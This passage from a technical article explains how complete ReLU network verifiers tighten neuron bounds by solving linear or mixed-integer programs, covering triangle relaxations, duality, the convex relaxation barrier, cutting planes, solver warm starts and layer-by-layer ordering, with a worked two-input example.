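# Tightening ReLU bounds by solving a linear or mixed-integer program for each neuron in complete neural network verifiers

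## What neuron bounds are and why a verifier tightens them

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained network behaves over a whole region of inputs. A typical question is whether any small change to an image, up to a stated size, can alter the label that a classifier gives it. Testing can only sample the infinitely many points in such a region, so it may miss an input that fails. Verifiers that cover the whole region usually split the problem into cases. Before splitting, they compute each neuron's bounds, which are lower and upper limits on the value that enters it. The number of cases depends on how tight these bounds are. Rough bounds take very little computation. To tighten them, the verifier solves an optimization problem for each end of each neuron's range, often with a commercial solver such as Gurobi. Solving these problems can take longer than the search through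 cases, even though the tighter bounds shorten that search.

### ReLU networks and verification queries

Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. In a ReLU network, the neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, x). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early verifier for such networks, calls a neuron active when its pre-activation is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its pre-activation is negative and the output is zero. The graph of a ReLU is therefore two straight lines that meet at zero. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, only linear arithmetic remains.

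A verification query combines a network with a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call these the precondition and the postcondition. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition yields an output that meets the postcondition. The precondition is often a box, which gives each input its own lower and upper limit. The verifier looks for an input in the box that satisfies the negated postcondition. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds throughout the box.

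Any formal method should be sound, which *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) defines to mean that any property the tool establishes is true of the program's actual executions. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes a complete verifier as one that gives a definite answer to any query if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier approximates the network's outputs with a set that includes outputs the network can't produce, so it has to leave some queries undecided. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves queries undecided, so its speed determines how many it answers.

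### A small network

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1].

- The first layer has three neurons with pre-activations a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 - x2 and a3 = x1.
- Their outputs are h1 = max(0, a1), h2 = max(0, a2) and h3 = max(0, a3).
- The second layer receives the weighted sum s = h1 + h2 - 2·h3, and each neuron there has s plus its own bias as its pre-activation.

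A range for s gives the range of every second-layer neuron by a simple shift.

This example is small enough to find the exact range of s by algebra. If x1 is at least |x2|, then a1 and a2 are both non-negative, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, and the term -2·h3 cancels it, so s is 0. If x1 is at most -|x2|, all three outputs are zero and s is again 0. For the remaining inputs, |x2| exceeds |x1|, exactly one of a1 and a2 is positive, and s equals |x2| - |x1|. This reaches its maximum of 1 at x1 = 0 with x2 = 1 or x2 = -1, so the exact range of s is [0, 1].

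Now suppose one second-layer neuron has a bias of -1.25. Its pre-activation lies in [-1.25, -0.25], so its output is zero for every input in the box. To verify that this output stays below 0.1, a verifier checks the negated condition, that some input in the box gives an output of at least 0.1. No such input exists, so the correct answer is UNSAT. In a real network, a verifier cannot count on such simple algebra and has to reach the answer through bounds and case distinctions.

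### Stable neurons and the search over unstable ones

A neuron is stable if its bounds prove that its pre-activation never changes sign over the input box, and unstable otherwise. Tjeng and colleagues call a neuron stably inactive if its upper bound is at most zero, and stably active if its lower bound is at least zero. The verifier can replace a stably inactive neuron with the constant zero and a stably active one with its pre-activation, so neither needs a case distinction.

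Whether a neuron counts as stable depends on what its bounds prove, which can be less than what is true. The neuron with bias -1.25 is inactive everywhere in the box, but a verifier whose upper bound for it is above zero must treat it as unstable and allow for an active case that never occurs. The first-layer neurons a1 and a2 actually range over [-2, 2] and a3 over [-1, 1], so no method can make these three neurons stable on this box.

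Each unstable neuron can be active or inactive, so m of them allow up to 2^m combinations. The small network has up to 8, or 16 if the second-layer neuron also counts as unstable. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations if all of them are unstable. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm is fast on every query.

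Verifiers build a search tree to avoid listing the combinations one at a time. The root is the original query, with no neuron fixed. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, then repeats the step inside each. If a subproblem's constraints contradict one another, the verifier discards it and every combination below it. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents the verifier Planet, in which a satisfiability (SAT) solver chooses the statuses of the neurons and a linear constraint solver checks whether the choices so far are compatible. A SAT solver is a program for true-or-false decisions, and pairing it with a solver for another kind of constraint is characteristic of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT).

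In the small network, if the verifier fixes the neurons of a1 and a2 as active, then a1 + a2 = 2·x1 cannot be negative, so the neuron of a3 is also active and needs no split. (At the single point x1 = x2 = 0, its pre-activation is zero and both statuses give the same output.) In this part of the tree, s equals zero, so an output of 0.1 is impossible and the verifier can close the branch after two decisions instead of four.

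### Linear programs, integer programs and relaxations

A linear program (LP) minimizes or maximizes a linear expression whose real-valued variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle even large LPs efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson describe the network exactly by giving each neuron one variable that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active).

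With that description a solver could in principle compute the exact range of every neuron, but a MILP solver also works through a search tree, this time over the 0/1 variables. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues point out in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) that computing exact neuron bounds is NP-hard. A verifier that required exact bounds everywhere would have to repeat, for many neurons, the kind of hard search that the bounds are meant to avoid.

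Verifiers usually relax the problem, replacing difficult constraints with weaker ones that every true solution still satisfies. The relaxed network allows all the behaviours of the real network and some others. The maximum over this larger set is at least as high as the true maximum, and the minimum is at least as low, so the resulting bounds are valid but may be loose. The standard relaxation replaces the bent graph of each unstable ReLU with a triangle around it, which turns the MILP into an LP.

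The triangle's size depends on the neuron's own bounds. Puranik and Sahinidis (2017), in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, state the general principle in optimization that smaller domains give tighter relaxations. Better bounds therefore help even when they don't make a neuron stable. They narrow its triangle, which excludes more impossible behaviours, so the verifier can close some branches higher in the tree. Tjeng and colleagues note that loose bounds on one unit lead to looser bounds in later layers, so tightening a neuron's bounds also helps the layers after it.

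### Two cheap ranges for the same sum

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, takes a range for each term of a sum and adds up the extremes. In the small network, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2] and h3 lies in [0, 1]. This gives s a lower bound of 0 + 0 - 2 = -2 and an upper bound of 2 + 2 - 0 = 4.

No input comes near the upper limit. For h1 to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, and for h2 to equal 2, x1 must be 1 and x2 must be -1. For h3 to be zero, x1 must not be positive. These conditions can't all hold at once, but interval arithmetic treats the three terms as though they had separate inputs.

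Back-substitution keeps some of the connection between the terms. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear expressions back to the inputs, where the extremes over a box are easy to read off. DeepPoly and CROWN are two well-known methods of this kind, and neither needs an LP solver. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which gives

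- h1 ≤ a1/2 + 1,
- h2 ≤ a2/2 + 1,
- h3 ≤ a3/2 + 1/2.

The lower line passes through zero, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. A simple rule uses only slope 0 or slope 1, so that each output h is at least 0 or at least its pre-activation a.

To bound s from above, we add the upper lines of h1 and h2, which cancels x2 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. Bounding the term -2·h3 from above requires a lower line for h3. A lower line with slope 0 gives s ≤ x1 + 2, and one with slope 1 gives s ≤ 2 - x1. Both bounds have a maximum of 3 over the box.

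The lower bound uses the upper line of h3, which gives -2·h3 ≥ -x1 - 1. With slope 0 for both h1 and h2, s ≥ -x1 - 1. With slope 1 for both, s ≥ x1 - 1. If one has slope 0 and the other slope 1, the bound is x2 - 1 or -x2 - 1. Each of these bounds has a minimum of -2 over the box, so back-substitution with these slopes gives [-2, 3]. Slopes strictly between 0 and 1 can give a tighter bound on this network, but the method then has to find good ones.

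| Method | Range of s | Range with bias -1.25 | Status of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [-2, 4] | [-3.25, 2.75] | unstable |
| Back-substitution, slopes 0 or 1 | [-2, 3] | [-3.25, 1.75] | unstable |
| Exact | [0, 1] | [-1.25, -0.25] | stably inactive |

Neither fast method proves that the neuron with bias -1.25 is inactive. Proving this requires lowering the upper bound on s from 3 to 1.25 or less. That alone would settle this query, because a neuron that is always inactive cannot output 0.1.

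Better bounds can greatly reduce the search needed to verify real networks. Tjeng and colleagues verified a classifier of handwritten digits against small perturbations of each test image. When they computed bounds for the small box around each image, the main search visited 1.91 nodes and took 0.08 seconds on average. When they instead computed one set of bounds for the whole space of valid images, the averages rose to about 650 nodes and 56 seconds. The two runs differ in the region over which the bounds hold, not only in the method that computes them, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of tight bounds than for the value of solving LPs.

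*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives more direct evidence, though of a smaller effect. It compared interval bounds with LP bounds on 1,080 trained networks. On problems that the solver finished with both, solving took 0.57 times as long with LP bounds (geometric mean). The LP bounds did not substantially increase the number of problems finished within the time limit.

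Tightening the bounds this way means solving two optimization problems for every neuron, one for each end of its range. A network with 300 ReLUs needs up to 600, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the computation scales badly with deep and large networks.

### Where the technique came from

Tightening a variable's bounds by solving an optimization problem predates neural network verification. The method comes from global optimization, which looks for the best overall solution to problems where a solution can be better than all its neighbours without being the best overall. A 2019 conference abstract, *Variable Bounds Tightening for Nonconvex MINLP with Application to Multiperiod Blending*, cites a 1995 paper by Quesada and Grossmann on chemical process networks for the LP-based form. The method is commonly called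 optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT), though many authors write "optimality-based". Puranik and Sahinidis object to the second name because the method only removes values that no feasible solution can take, regardless of which solution is best.

Researchers in that field already knew that the technique was powerful but took a lot of computation. *Three Enhancements for Optimization-Based Bound Tightening* counts it among the most effective ways to shrink variable ranges and also among the most computationally demanding, and reports an average speedup of 17% to 19% on hard problems. According to Puranik and Sahinidis, solvers tend to apply it only at the root of the search, or only to some of the variables.

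Two groups brought the idea to ReLU verification in 2017. In May, Ehlers used LPs in Planet to minimize and maximize the value of every neuron before the search, and included the query's constraints in those LPs. In November, Tjeng and colleagues used LP bounds to prepare a MILP for the whole query. They reported solving times two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, in part because the bounds proved a large share of those neurons stable.

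SMT-style verification thus had LP tightening early on and later adopted MILP tightening too. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists both LP-based and MILP-based tightening among its analyses, but Marabou runs back-substitution by default.

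## Writing and solving the linear program for one neuron

Back-substitution gave the sum s in the small network a range of [-2, 3]. It uses only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, chosen before the lines are combined. A linear program keeps both lower edges of each ReLU as constraints, and the solver finds the combination that gives the tightest bound. This narrows the range of s to [-1, 2].

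### The program in full

The bounding program for one neuron, the target, has a variable for each input of the network. It also has two variables for each neuron in the layers before the target, the pre-activation a and the output h. The verifier must already have a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each of these earlier pre-activations. The constraints are:

- for each input, the lower and upper limit that the box gives it;
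- for each earlier neuron, the equation that sets a equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias;
- for each stably active neuron, h = a;
- for each stably inactive neuron, h = 0;
- for each unstable neuron, the three inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u·(a - l)/(u - l).

The objective is the target neuron's pre-activation, which the solver minimizes to get the lower bound and maximizes to get the upper bound.

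The three inequalities for an unstable neuron form the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers used in Planet. On a plot of h against a, the first two follow the two arms of the ReLU, and the third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no smaller convex region contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The triangle rises furthest above the graph at a = 0, where the gap is -l·u/(u - l). This gap is 1 for h1, whose pre-activation lies between -2 and 2, and 1/2 for h3, whose pre-activation lies between -1 and 1. Better bounds that halve both l and u also halve the gap.

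The triangle also keeps a between l and u, so an unstable neuron needs no separate limits on a. For a stable neuron, such limits can still exclude some values of a if they come from a different method. Salman and colleagues include them for every neuron.

The same LP follows from relaxing the exact mixed-integer formulation of the network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, start with one 0/1 variable per unstable ReLU and let it take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating that variable gives exactly the triangle relaxation.

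### Why each optimum is a valid bound

The pre-activations and outputs from any run of the network satisfy all the constraints, because the equations describe the network exactly and each triangle contains the graph of its ReLU between l and u. The program is therefore a relaxation of the network, so its minimum and maximum are valid bounds.

This argument holds only if l and u are valid for every earlier neuron, so the verifier works forward from the inputs. A first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so interval arithmetic already gives its exact bounds over a box. Those bounds determine the triangles in the second layer's programs. Solving these programs gives the bounds needed to add triangles to the third layer's programs, and so on.

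The program leaves out the target's own layer and all later ones, because the target's pre-activation does not depend on them. Adding a later layer whose bounds came from the same relaxation would slow the solver down without tightening the target's bounds, because any solution for the earlier layers could be extended to satisfy the new constraints. Later layers can matter when the verifier has independent information about them, such as a condition on the network's output.

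### Solving the program for s

For s, the program has eight variables: two inputs, three pre-activations and three outputs. After substituting the pre-activations, the triangle constraints are:

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 and h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1;
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 - x2 and h2 ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + 1;
- h3 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ x1 and h3 ≤ x1/2 + 1/2.

We maximize the objective s = h1 + h2 - 2·h3 by making h1 and h2 as large as possible and h3 as small as possible. The upper limits of h1 and h2 add up to x1 + 2, and the smallest permitted h3 is max(x1, 0). The best value of s for a given x1 is therefore 2 - |x1|, which is largest at x1 = 0, where s = 2. x2 cancels out, so it can take any value. One optimal solution is x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. In the real network, h1, h2, h3 and s are all 0 at this input.

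To minimize s, we set h3 to its upper limit, where its term contributes -x1 - 1 to s. The lowest possible value of h1 + h2 is 2·x1 if x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The lowest s for a given x1 is therefore |x1| - 1, so the minimum is -1. The solver finds it at x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 0 and h3 = 1/2.

Both errors come from the gaps in the triangles at zero. The maximum uses the full gap of 1 for both h1 and h2. The minimum uses the gap of 1/2 for h3, which is doubled because h3 has weight -2.

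If a second-layer neuron has a bias of -2.25, the LP bounds its pre-activation to [-3.25, -0.25], which proves the neuron inactive. Back-substitution with slopes 0 or 1 gives [-4.25, 0.75], so the neuron remains unstable. If the bias is 1.5 instead, the LP's lower bound of 0.5 proves the neuron active, but back-substitution's lower bound of -0.5 does not.

For the neuron with bias -1.25, the LP still gives a range of [-2.25, 0.75], which is too loose for the verifier to rule out an output of 0.1. The verifier needs further constraints, a case split or integer variables, which can recover the exact range of s.

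On trained networks, the average gain over interval arithmetic is similar. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, LP bounds were on average 0.54 times as wide as interval bounds (geometric mean), and the share of neurons proved stable rose by 5.5 percentage points. The networks had up to ten hidden layers. In one of the deepest, the LPs reduced the last layer's bounds by a factor of about 100, because interval bounds grow exponentially with depth.

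### Matching the LP with better slopes

Back-substitution can reach the LP's range for s, [-1, 2], without an LP solver if it uses a lower slope of 1/2. For the upper bound, the line h3 ≥ x1/2 gives -2·h3 ≤ -x1. Adding the upper lines of h1 and h2 cancels the inputs and gives s ≤ x1 + 2 - x1 = 2. For the lower bound, a slope of 1/2 for both h1 and h2 gives h1 + h2 ≥ x1. The inputs cancel again, so s ≥ x1 - x1 - 1 = -1.

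LP duality explains why this works. Take the constraints of the program, multiply each by a non-negative weight and add them up. If the sum has the form "s is at most some number", that number is a valid upper bound on s. The dual problem is to find the weights that make the number as small as possible, and for an LP with an optimum, the smallest such number equals the program's maximum. For s, it is enough to give weight 1 to each of four constraints:

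- h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- h2 ≤ (x1 - x2)/2 + 1
- -h3 ≤ 0
- -h3 ≤ -x1

They add up to h1 + h2 - 2·h3 ≤ 2.

The last two constraints are the lower edges of h3's triangle, and weighting them equally gives a single lower line with slope 1/2. In general, a lower line with slope α combines h ≥ a with weight α and h ≥ 0 with weight 1 - α. Choosing slopes for back-substitution therefore also chooses dual weights. A slope of 0 or 1 puts all the weight on one edge, so neither could reach 2.

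*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a practical method. The method starts from an ordinary choice of slopes and improves them in small steps along the gradient of the bound, which a GPU can do for many problems in parallel. Given the same bounds on the earlier neurons, the best slopes give the same result as the LP. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the method can stop at any time and still return one. Salman and colleagues point out that stopping early is safe when solving the dual, but an unfinished solution of the original program proves no bound.

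Optimized slopes can give tighter bounds than some LPs. If a verifier computes the earlier bounds with a fast method and then builds one LP for the output, those earlier bounds fix the triangles in the LP. Xu and colleagues also optimize the slopes used to compute the earlier bounds, which shrinks the triangles. This advantage disappears if the verifier has already solved LPs for the lower and upper bounds of every earlier neuron. By duality, no choice of slopes gives tighter earlier bounds than those LPs, so the final bound cannot be tighter either.

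An LP solver is still useful when the program has constraints that back-substitution cannot take into account. Each decision to fix a neuron as active or inactive during the search adds such a constraint. Xu and colleagues show that plain back-substitution can miss a contradiction between these decisions, which makes the search incomplete. Their verifier therefore calls an LP solver to check for contradictions, but only when necessary, and it ran about 30 times as fast as a basic search that used LPs throughout. No neuron has been fixed when bounds are computed before the search, so this check is not needed there, and the choice between an LP solver and back-substitution depends mostly on how close the optimized slopes come to the LP's answer in the time available.

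### LP-ALL and the convex relaxation barrier

In 2019 it was unclear how much of the looseness in fast verifiers came from poor slopes and how much from the triangle relaxation itself. Salman and colleagues tested this with a procedure they called LP-ALL, which solves the LPs exactly for every neuron. They worked layer by layer, minimizing and maximizing each pre-activation over the triangle relaxation. Using these bounds, they then solved one more LP for each wrong label to see whether its score could exceed that of the correct label.

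They applied the procedure to classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The classifiers included fully connected networks with one to nine hidden layers and several convolutional designs. Some were trained normally, some on adversarial examples, and some with a method that directly improves what an LP relaxation can prove.

Salman and colleagues had around 100 million LPs to solve, and the computation took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 LPs for ten images, or roughly 11 days at 10 seconds per LP. The LPs took longer to solve in wider and deeper networks, and in later layers of the same network. Their implementation did not simplify stable neurons, which may be why robustly trained networks took longer than ordinary ones. A verifier that replaces each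 stable ReLU with h = a or h = 0 would avoid some of that work.

The table shows results on the robust error of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some permitted perturbation. An attack that searches for failing inputs gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The MILP column comes from the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues with a time limit of one hour, and it shows a range where that method left images undecided.

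| Training | Perturbation | Attack | MILP | LP-ALL | Fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LP-based robust training | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

LP-ALL improved on the fast method in every case. For the network trained on adversarial examples, it lowered the upper limit by about 10 percentage points, but that limit was still 27 points above the highest value that the MILP results allow. The gap was small only for the network trained for this kind of proof.

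A second experiment measured the largest perturbation that each method could prove harmless, on ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the proved size was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the size at which the attack succeeded. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The true limit lies between these two sizes, so the ratios overstate the LP's error by an unknown amount.

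LP-ALL reaches a limit that Salman and colleagues called the convex relaxation barrier. This limit applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately using only that neuron's own bounds, including back-substitution with any choice of slopes. They also proved that starting from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem leads to the same limit.

The small network has a barrier too. The bounds on its first layer are exact, so the whole difference between [-1, 2] and [0, 1] comes from relaxing the three ReLUs separately. At x1 = x2 = 0, the triangles for h1 and h2 each allow an output of 1. The two outputs cannot both be this large when x1 is zero, but each triangle constrains only one ReLU, so no single triangle can rule out the combination.

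The barrier limits proofs that use the relaxation alone. A complete verifier also splits neurons, so it can benefit from LP bounds that are far from exact, as long as they save enough splits to be worth computing.

### How later work got past the barrier

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it considers all the inputs to the neuron's weighted sum instead of only the sum. For h1, it replaces the triangle's upper line, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, with two inequalities, h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = -1, the triangle allows h1 to be as high as 1, while the new inequalities force it to its true value of 0.

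The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, but they don't all have to be in the LP at once. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues solve the ordinary LP first, find the inequality that its solution violates most, add it and solve again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

They compared four methods on the first 1,000 images of the MNIST test set, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified and the average time per image for two of their networks.

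| Method | 6 layers of 100 neurons | 9 layers of 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Back-substitution (DeepPoly) | 160 in 0.7 s | 259 in 5.6 s |
| Triangle LP for every neuron | 201 in 50.5 s | 307 in 2,824.7 s |
| Back-substitution with the new inequalities | 279 in 8.7 s | 392 in 57.2 s |
| LP with the new inequalities | 429 in 136.7 s | 528 in 3,450.7 s |

On the larger network, the triangle LPs took about 500 times as long as back-substitution and verified 48 more images. Back-substitution with the new inequalities verified more images than the triangle LPs on six of the seven networks tested, and took much less time. The plain triangle LP is a poor use of time for proofs without search on networks like these. Attacks failed on 842 images for the smaller network and 911 for the larger one, so that many might be verifiable, but even the best method verified far fewer.

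The new inequalities leave the range of s at [-1, 2], because the point x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1 satisfies all of them. Excluding that point requires a constraint that links the two neurons, such as h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, which holds for every input in the box. With this constraint, s is at most 1 - |x1|, so the upper bound drops from 2 to 1, the exact maximum of s. The neuron with bias -1.25 is then provably inactive, and the verifier can answer the query without splitting any neuron.

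Optimization researchers call a constraint like this a cutting plane, because it cuts away part of the relaxation without removing any real solution. Zhang and colleagues get their cutting planes from a commercial-style MILP solver with its search turned off. They extend back-substitution to use constraints on neurons from any layers, and give each constraint its own dual weight. The MILP solver runs on the CPU while the GPU computes bounds and searches. Their verifier solved every instance of oval20, a standard benchmark, in under 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 competition for neural network verifiers.

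Two methods from 2025 also avoid LP solvers. *SDP-CROWN* handles inputs that lie in a ball instead of a box. Ordinary back-substitution has to relax the ReLUs over a box that encloses the ball, and working with the ball directly can tighten the relaxation by up to a factor of √n for n inputs. *Clip-and-Verify* uses linear constraints that back-substitution already produces during the search to tighten bounds in any layer on the GPU. It reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. LP tightening now has to be compared with methods like these as well as with plain back-substitution.

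### Reusing the model from one neuron to the next

All the programs for one layer have the same constraints and differ only in the objective. The two programs for a single neuron differ only in whether the solver minimizes or maximizes. A verifier can therefore build the model once per layer and change just the objective between solves. When it moves to the next layer, it adds the variables, equations and triangles for the layer it has just bounded.

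This also lets the solver reuse its previous answer. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region until no neighbouring corner is better. If only the objective changes, the last optimum is still a corner of the region, so the solver can start from there. This warm start often leaves only a few steps. In s's program, for example, the maximization can begin at the corner where the minimization ended.

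Solvers offer primal and dual versions of the simplex method. The primal version moves between feasible corners to improve the objective, so it suits a change of objective. The dual version suits adding a constraint that cuts off the previous optimum. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, however, found the dual version faster for their LPs when they reused their models in Gurobi 8.1. Warm starts also limited the time added by their extra inequalities. With three rounds of added constraints per bound, the full procedure took only 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as the plain LPs on most of their networks.

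The main alternative to simplex is an interior-point method, which Gurobi calls barrier (unrelated to the convex relaxation barrier). It moves through the inside of the feasible region towards the optimum. It can use several processor cores on one large LP, but it is much harder to warm-start than simplex. Simplex is usually the first choice for thousands of similar LPs, though barrier may be better for a single LP from a very large network.

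The programs within a layer do not depend on one another's results, so a verifier can also solve them in parallel. Salman and colleagues sent theirs to a cluster as separate jobs. A verifier on one machine can give each processor core its own copy of the model and a share of the neurons, so that each core can still warm-start from its previous solve.

### Solving the programs in batches on a GPU

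GPUs have done little to speed up simplex because its steps depend on one another. Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, instead use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which improves an approximate solution and its dual weights together. This method mostly multiplies vectors by the constraint matrix. All the programs in a batch share that matrix, so the GPU can put their vectors side by side and process them in one multiplication. On a test problem from scheduling, these multiplications took about 0.03 milliseconds whether the batch held 32 programs or 512.

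Blin and colleagues designed their method for two uses, one of which is bound tightening. A layer of 200 neurons would supply up to 400 programs for one batch, but the next layer would have to wait for the results. The method stops when its errors fall below a chosen tolerance, so a verifier would need to check that the returned bounds are valid. They warn that comparisons that ignore warm starts can make the GPU look better than it is, because a simplex solver that begins at the previous optimum may need very few steps. They report that the faster choice depends on problem size and hardware.

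Their experiments used general integer programming benchmarks, so the speedup for neuron bounds is still unknown. According to *B³-PWL* (2026), exact batched LP solving on GPUs has so far been limited to particular subroutines, including bound tightening. *Fit-LRP* (November 2026) lists the lack of GPU support as a limitation of its LP-based verifier. Running on a CPU, that verifier still outperformed leading GPU-based ones on some of the hardest safety properties of control systems.

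## Choosing which neurons to bound, and in what order

Each bounding program uses the ranges of earlier neurons, so verifiers bound neurons in order from the network's inputs to its outputs. They also try to solve fewer programs, because bounding can take most of the running time. When Tjeng and colleagues verified a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, finding the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds that an average image needed. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then finished without branching on any neuron.

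### One layer at a time

For a network with K layers, numbered from the inputs, the basic procedure is:

```
for each neuron j in layer 1:
    find l[1,j] and u[1,j] by interval arithmetic

for k = 2 to K:
    for each neuron i in layer k-1:
        add the equation for its pre-activation a to the model
        if l[k-1,i] >= 0:        add h = a
        else if u[k-1,i] <= 0:   add h = 0
        else:                    add the triangle from l[k-1,i] to u[k-1,i]
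    for each neuron j in layer k, in any order or in parallel:
        l[k,j] = minimum of its pre-activation over the model
        u[k,j] = maximum of its pre-activation over the model
```

The last round bounds the network's outputs, which may already settle the query.

The first layer needs no solver if the inputs come from a box. Each input appears once in a first-layer sum and can vary independently of the others. To find the upper bound, interval arithmetic sets each input to the end of its range that makes the sum largest. The resulting corner of the box is an allowed input, so the network attains the bound. For a1 = x1 + x2, that corner is x1 = x2 = 1 and the bound is 2.

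This argument fails when a precondition links the inputs. If the query required x1 + x2 ≤ 1, interval arithmetic would still give a1 an upper bound of 2, but an LP would give the correct value of 1. First-layer programs contain no ReLUs, so the LP is always exact there if the input constraints are linear.

In networks with connections that skip layers, a verifier can bound a neuron as soon as it has bounds for every neuron that feeds into it, directly or through others.

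Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024), in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, bounded all 256 neurons of a layer at once, which was possible because the programs within a layer are independent. They requested 512 processor threads and gave each neuron two, solving its maximization and minimization one after the other. With a time limit on each program, a layer took at most one minute. On hardware like this, skipping a program saves computation but may not save time, because the layer takes as long as its slowest neuron.

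### What old bounds cost later layers

With enough processors, a verifier could bound all layers at the same time, but it would then have to build every program's triangle relaxations from the bounds that existed before the pass began.

Suppose a second-layer neuron in the small network has a bias of -0.5. Its pre-activation, s - 0.5, ranges over exactly [-0.5, 0.5], so no method can make it stable. Tighter bounds still shrink the largest gap of its triangle, -l·u/(u - l). Suppose also that a third-layer neuron's pre-activation is this neuron's output minus 1.75. The last column of the table gives the upper bound that an LP proves for the third-layer neuron using each row's triangle.

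| Source of the second-layer bounds | Range of s - 0.5 | Largest gap | Upper bound in the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [-2.5, 3.5] | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| Back-substitution, slopes 0 or 1 | [-2.5, 2.5] | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| LP | [-1.5, 1.5] | 0.75 | -0.25 |
| Exact | [-0.5, 0.5] | 0.25 | -1.25 |

In the first three rows, the first-layer triangles keep s at or below 2, so s - 0.5 is at most 1.5. The rows differ in the largest output that the second-layer triangle allows when s - 0.5 is 1.5. With interval bounds, the triangle's upper edge allows 3.5·(1.5 + 2.5)/6, or about 2.33. With LP bounds, the upper edge meets the ReLU at 1.5, so the output is at most 1.5. This difference determines whether the verifier can prove the third-layer neuron inactive.

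A verifier that bounded both layers at once would have only the triangle from interval or back-substitution bounds, and the third-layer neuron would stay unstable. A second pass would correct this because it could use the second-layer LP bounds. Each pass settles one more layer, so a network with K layers needs K - 1 passes to reach the bounds that the layer-by-layer order finds in one. Extra processors can speed up the passes, but they have to solve many programs repeatedly.

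An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues suggests how far looseness can spread in a trained network. Several earlier verifiers had treated each ReLU's pre-activation as ranging from -M to M, where M is the larger of -l and u. For a neuron that ranges from -0.5 to 3, this raises the largest gap from 0.43 to 1.5. When Tjeng and colleagues made the same change in their own verifier, the average time to find bounds rose from 3.44 to 4,465 seconds per image. The main search went from 0.08 to 133 seconds and from about 2 nodes to 1,279, and 3% of the images timed out. The looseness probably compounds from layer to layer, because looser triangles leave more neurons undecided in the next layer, which adds more programs and more loose triangles.

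### Cheap bounds first

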